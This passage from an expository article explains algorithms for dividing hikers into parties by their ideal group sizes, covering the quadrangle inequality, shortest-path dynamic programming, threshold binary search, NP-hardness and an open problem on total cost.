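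We line up the hikers by ideal size. It would help if the best partition simply cut this line into blocks, so that each party consisted of neighbours. For the total cost, this is true if the cost function satisfies a condition called the quadrangle inequality. For ideal sizes x ≤ y and party sizes s ≤ t, it requires

$$\text{cost}(x,s)+\text{cost}(y,t)\ \le\ \text{cost}(x,t)+\text{cost}(y,s)$$

whenever both parties are at least as large as both ideal sizes. The reverse quadrangle inequality requires the same when both parties are at most as large as both ideal sizes. So if two hikers are both in parties that are too large, or both in parties that are too small, it is never worse to give the smaller party to the hiker with the smaller ideal. With distance as the cost, the two sides are equal. With squared distance, ideal sizes 1 and 2 and parties of 3 and 4 give 4 + 4 = 8 on the left and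 9 + 1 = 10 on the right.

If a hiker is in a larger party than someone further along the line, swapping the two doesn't raise the total cost. The inequality gives this directly when both parties are too large or both too small for the two hikers. The other cases follow from the inequality and from costs not falling as the gap widens. Each swap also reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, so some best partition has party sizes that never decrease along the line. Hikers in parties of the same size then stand next to one another, and we can regroup them into blocks without changing anybody's cost.

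The condition excludes some plausible cost functions. Suppose five hikers have ideal group sizes 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and each hiker's cost is the square root of the distance from the ideal, so that each further step adds less. The best partition, written by ideal sizes, is {2, 2} and {1, 3, 3}. It makes only one hiker unhappy and costs √2 (about 1.41), while any partition into neighbours costs at least 2. If the cost is the distance itself, {2, 2} and {1, 3, 3} also costs 2, so the best partition into neighbours does just as well.

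### The cheapest way to cut the line

A line of n hikers can be cut into blocks in 2^(n−1) ways, but there are only n(n + 1)/2 possible blocks. The program first calculates the cost of each. Take four hikers with ideal sizes 1, 2, 3 and 3, and let the cost be the distance:

| First hiker in the party | Party of 1 | Party of 2 | Party of 3 | Party of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal size 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
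| Ideal size 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Ideal size 3 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Ideal size 3 | 2 | | | |

The program fills each column in one pass along the line. From one entry to the next, it adds the cost of the hiker who joins the block and subtracts the cost of the one who leaves. The egalitarian version tracks the largest cost in the block instead of the sum.

The best partition is now a shortest path along the line, where each step covers one block and its length is the block's cost. The cheapest ways to place the first one, two and three hikers cost 0, 1 and 1. For all four, the last party can start at any hiker:

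- Starting at the fourth hiker costs 1 + 2 = 3.
- Starting at the third also costs 1 + 2 = 3.
- Starting at the second costs 0 + 1 = 1.
- Starting at the first costs 7.

The best partition is therefore {1} and {2, 3, 3}, with a total cost of 1.

The organiser may also be willing to leave up to q hikers at home, at no cost. The program then records two numbers at each point of the path, the next hiker to place and how many have stayed home so far. A step of length 0 skips one hiker and raises the second number by one. This works because a skipped hiker never needs to be in the middle of a block. If a skipped hiker is in the middle and their ideal size is at least the size of the party, the last member's ideal size is at least as large as theirs, so the two can trade places at no extra cost. Otherwise the skipped hiker can trade with the first member.

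There are about n(q + 1) points and at most n + 1 steps from each, so Constantinescu and colleagues get a running time proportional to n²(q + 1). In the example, the total cost doesn't fall if one or two hikers stay home. It falls to 0 only if the hiker with ideal size 1 goes alone.

The egalitarian version also looks for a shortest path, but the length of a path is its longest step, and the quadrangle inequality isn't needed. The two aims may rank partitions differently. For example, the partition into {1, 2} and {3, 3} has the same worst cost as the best partition above, 1, but its total cost is 3.

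This method is much faster than the table for the hiking problem but can't replace it, because a cost function shared by everyone treats hikers with the same ideal size identically. Hikers A and B may both have an ideal size of 2, yet B accepts walking alone and A doesn't.

### When each hiker has their own costs

Now let each hiker have a separate cost for every party size, with the only requirement that these costs fall up to the hiker's ideal size and rise after it. For the five hikers, the costs might be:

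| Hiker | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To minimise the worst cost, we can choose a threshold and let each hiker approve the sizes that cost them no more than it. Each hiker's approved sizes form an interval because the costs are single-peaked. A partition that keeps everyone's cost within the threshold exists exactly when these intervals have a wonderful partition, so each threshold gives one hiking problem.

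With a threshold of 1, each person approves the sizes in the intervals at the start of this section. E approves only 4 and 5, and no division into parties satisfies everyone. With a threshold of 2, E also approves a party of three. A and B can then form a pair, and C, D and E a party of three, so the lowest possible worst cost is 2.

The answer must be one of the costs in the table, and there are at most n² of them. The program sorts them and uses binary search, which here tries 3, then 1, then 2. For 100 hikers there are up to 10,000 thresholds, but at most 14 hiking problems to solve. The running time is at most proportional to n^5 log n.

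Conversely, any approval problem becomes a worst-cost problem if approved sizes cost 0 and all others cost 1. A wonderful partition then exists exactly when the lowest worst cost is 0. Minimising the worst cost is therefore NP-hard for arbitrary costs, because the hiking problem is NP-hard for arbitrary approvals. With single-peaked costs, the method works for any fixed order of the sizes, because the algorithm for the hiking problem does.

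### The total cost remains open

The threshold method can't minimise the total cost, because it doesn't distinguish between a partition in which one hiker bears a cost of 2 and one in which everybody does. Cutting the line into blocks can also fail when hikers have their own costs. Suppose the ideal sizes are again 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, with distance as the cost, but the hiker with ideal size 1 minds each extra person only half as much as the others do. Then {2, 2} and {1, 3, 3} costs 1, while the best partition into neighbours costs 1.5. Who should be in the larger party now depends on how strongly each hiker feels, as well as on their ideal sizes.

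The problem of minimising total cost has been solved in two special cases. In the first, all hikers share a cost function that satisfies the quadrangle inequalities. In the second, each hiker has a cost of 0 inside an interval and a fixed cost outside it, which is the weighted version of satisfying as many hikers as possible. Constantinescu and colleagues left the problem open for single-peaked costs in general, and it appears to remain open.

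*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* proves that when people take places in a network, it is NP-complete to decide whether their total satisfaction can reach a given level. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding a set of places that are all linked to one another, so it doesn't carry over to hikers, who can form any parties they like.
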